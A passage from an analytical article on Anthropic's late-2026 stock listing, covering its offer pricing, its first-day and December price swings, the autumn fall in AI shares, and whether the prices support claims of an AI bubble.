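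The recovery before the listing fits this explanation. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that its annual revenue rate had grown by $10 billion in October, and eight days later it sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Markets were still nervous that week. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) lists worries including turmoil at Nvidia, a possible crackdown by the new Congress and public hostility to AI. Anthropic's growth had probably encouraged investors to bid more despite these worries, although some may have been willing to accept that valuation all along and were only bargaining on 6 November.

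The banks had their own reason to start low. Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that asking for less than people expect "allows investors to 'bid up' the IPO". Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) explains that banks also usually set the final price somewhat below what they think the shares will trade for, so that their clients begin with a gain. The first-day rise of 17% was close to the average of nearly 20% for American listings since 1980, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor who has long tracked them.

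If the banks expected the shares to trade at $97.17, their first-day close, then selling them at $83 took about $250 billion off the valuation, half the gap between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. But investors were already talking about $1.5 trillion five weeks before the banks set the final price, and the banks raised both the price and the number of shares at the end. Cautious pricing is a good explanation for the 10 November price range and some of the first-day jump, but not for the slide in October.

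Whether the $83 offer price was too low depends on the date of comparison. At the first day's close, the shares Anthropic sold were worth about $16 billion more than it had sold them for. At the close on 24 November they were worth slightly less than it had sold them for, and by 7 December they were worth $36 billion more. Lichtenberg quotes Ashley MacNeill of Vista Equity Partners, who spent 12 years taking technology companies public at Morgan Stanley, complaining that Anthropic "can't figure out how to price its IPO".

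### The autumn fall in AI shares

Anthropic listed during a severe fall in technology shares. Nvidia reached its record high on 6 October. By 20 November it had lost 47.5%, and the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, had lost 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. In Asia, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank fell by 14.5% and the Taiwanese market by 6.7% on 20 November. The Nasdaq Composite's losses that day erased its gains for 2026, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*.

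Griffin had warned about spare chips and disappointed customers, and fears that AI spending could not last contributed to this fall, as did tighter credit. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also left in November after a scandal, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the SEC was looking into the company's accounting. Nvidia had just raised its revenue forecast because of strong demand for its chips. American voters had also turned against new data centres, which could slow construction even if customers were satisfied with AI.

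AI shares surged on Monday 23 November on news of Huang's return, and the Nasdaq 100 was up 5.8% by the afternoon, according to Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*. The rebound suggests that his departure had caused a good part of the autumn's losses. Those losses are weak evidence that AI shares had been overpriced, because Huang's job has little to do with how much computing the world will buy in 2030. Anthropic's shares slipped that Monday and fell another 6.5% on Tuesday, so they were not simply following the market.

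Technology shares fell again on 4 December. On 8 December the Nasdaq 100 was almost 3% below its 2 December level, judging by the market data printed with Moadel's report and his earlier *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026). Anthropic's shares touched a record $123.18 on 3 December, then lost about 3% between that day's close and the close on 7 December.

In October the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones compared the market with early 2000. The Nasdaq Composite rose by about a quarter between New Year and its peak on 10 March 2000. It lost a third of its value in the next five weeks, regained about half of that loss by September, and then fell until October 2002, when it was 78% below the peak. The comparison is consistent with Ruggie's advice to stay in the market in 2026 if it refers to January 2000, when investors could still make money by staying in, but not if it refers to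 March.

The fall in the autumn of 2026 was milder than the one in the spring of 2000, at 18% in a little over six weeks. The rally in Anthropic's shares does not rule out Jones's comparison, because stocks also recovered strongly in the summer of 2000 before falling further. But many falls of this size are not followed by a longer crash. The Nasdaq Composite lost almost a quarter of its value between December 2024 and April 2025, then reached a new record by the end of June 2025.

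### What the prices say about Griffin's warning

If AI shares were overpriced in October, as Griffin thought, a lower valuation for Anthropic is what one would expect. It is also what one would expect if money simply became more expensive. With steady growth, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. For a profit of $60 billion and a gap of 3 percentage points:

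V = $60 billion / 0.03 = $2 trillion

If investors then require one point more:

V = $60 billion / 0.04 = $1.5 trillion

The hypothetical company has lost a quarter of its value although its business is as good as before, and the people who valued it at $2 trillion were right to do so given the returns available to them. If investors expected its growth to be one percentage point slower, its value would fall by the same amount. Both changes were affecting Anthropic in October, so ordinary repricing could account for the whole drop.

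The recovery to $2.1 trillion doesn't refute Griffin either. Someone who thought the shares too expensive at $83 has more reason to think so at $115.68, unless there has been good news about future profits. The share price by itself is of little use for testing whether there is a bubble, because someone who believes in one can interpret a fall as the start of its collapse and a rise as further overpricing.

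### Was there a buying rush?

Ruggie's forecast is easier to compare with the first day of trading. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and reached $115.10. By 12:17 in New York, soon after trading began, Google Finance showed a volume of 312 million shares, nearly a third of the 980 million in the main offering. Many of the sellers were probably investors who had bought their shares at the $83 offer price the night before.

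The rush ended within the week, and by the close of 24 November people who had bought at the opening price were down 27%. An analyst quoted in Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called that day's fall "the real price discovery", but eight days later the price was 36% higher. As explained in the discussion of Ruggie's forecast, trading in such a small part of the company can move the price a long way. Employees who were free to sell added to the swings.

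Ruggie expected the listings to set off a frenzy for AI investments in general, but between 19 November and 7 December Oracle's shares fell 14%, Nvidia's fell 10% and CoreWeave's barely moved, while Anthropic's rose 19%. Investors seem to have been choosing one company over others rather than buying anything connected with AI. That is closer to what Griffin described in October, when he said that investors had started to ask which companies would keep their profits.

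The cause of the December rally is unclear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) notes that the record of 3 December came just after Anthropic announced discoveries in cryptography, and that an earlier rise coincided with a policy proposal from its chief executive, but the timing does not show that either event caused the rise. Some traders may also have been buying in anticipation of purchases by index funds, since Nasdaq was due to name the new members of the Nasdaq 100 on 11 December. On 8 December Reuters reported that five American state leaders wanted to delay Anthropic's entry into a major index because its share price was so volatile.

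They had a point about the volatility. Anthropic's shares moved by about 6% a day on average, on the days for which reports give both that day's closing price and the previous one. A share that moves 6% a day, and is equally likely to rise or fall, will typically end up about 20% away from where it started after 11 trading days, the time from the first close to the close on 7 December. The 19% gain is therefore about the size of move that chance alone would produce. Even a 40% move, which chance would seldom produce, would show only that investors had changed their minds about Anthropic, and they could have been wrong before or after.
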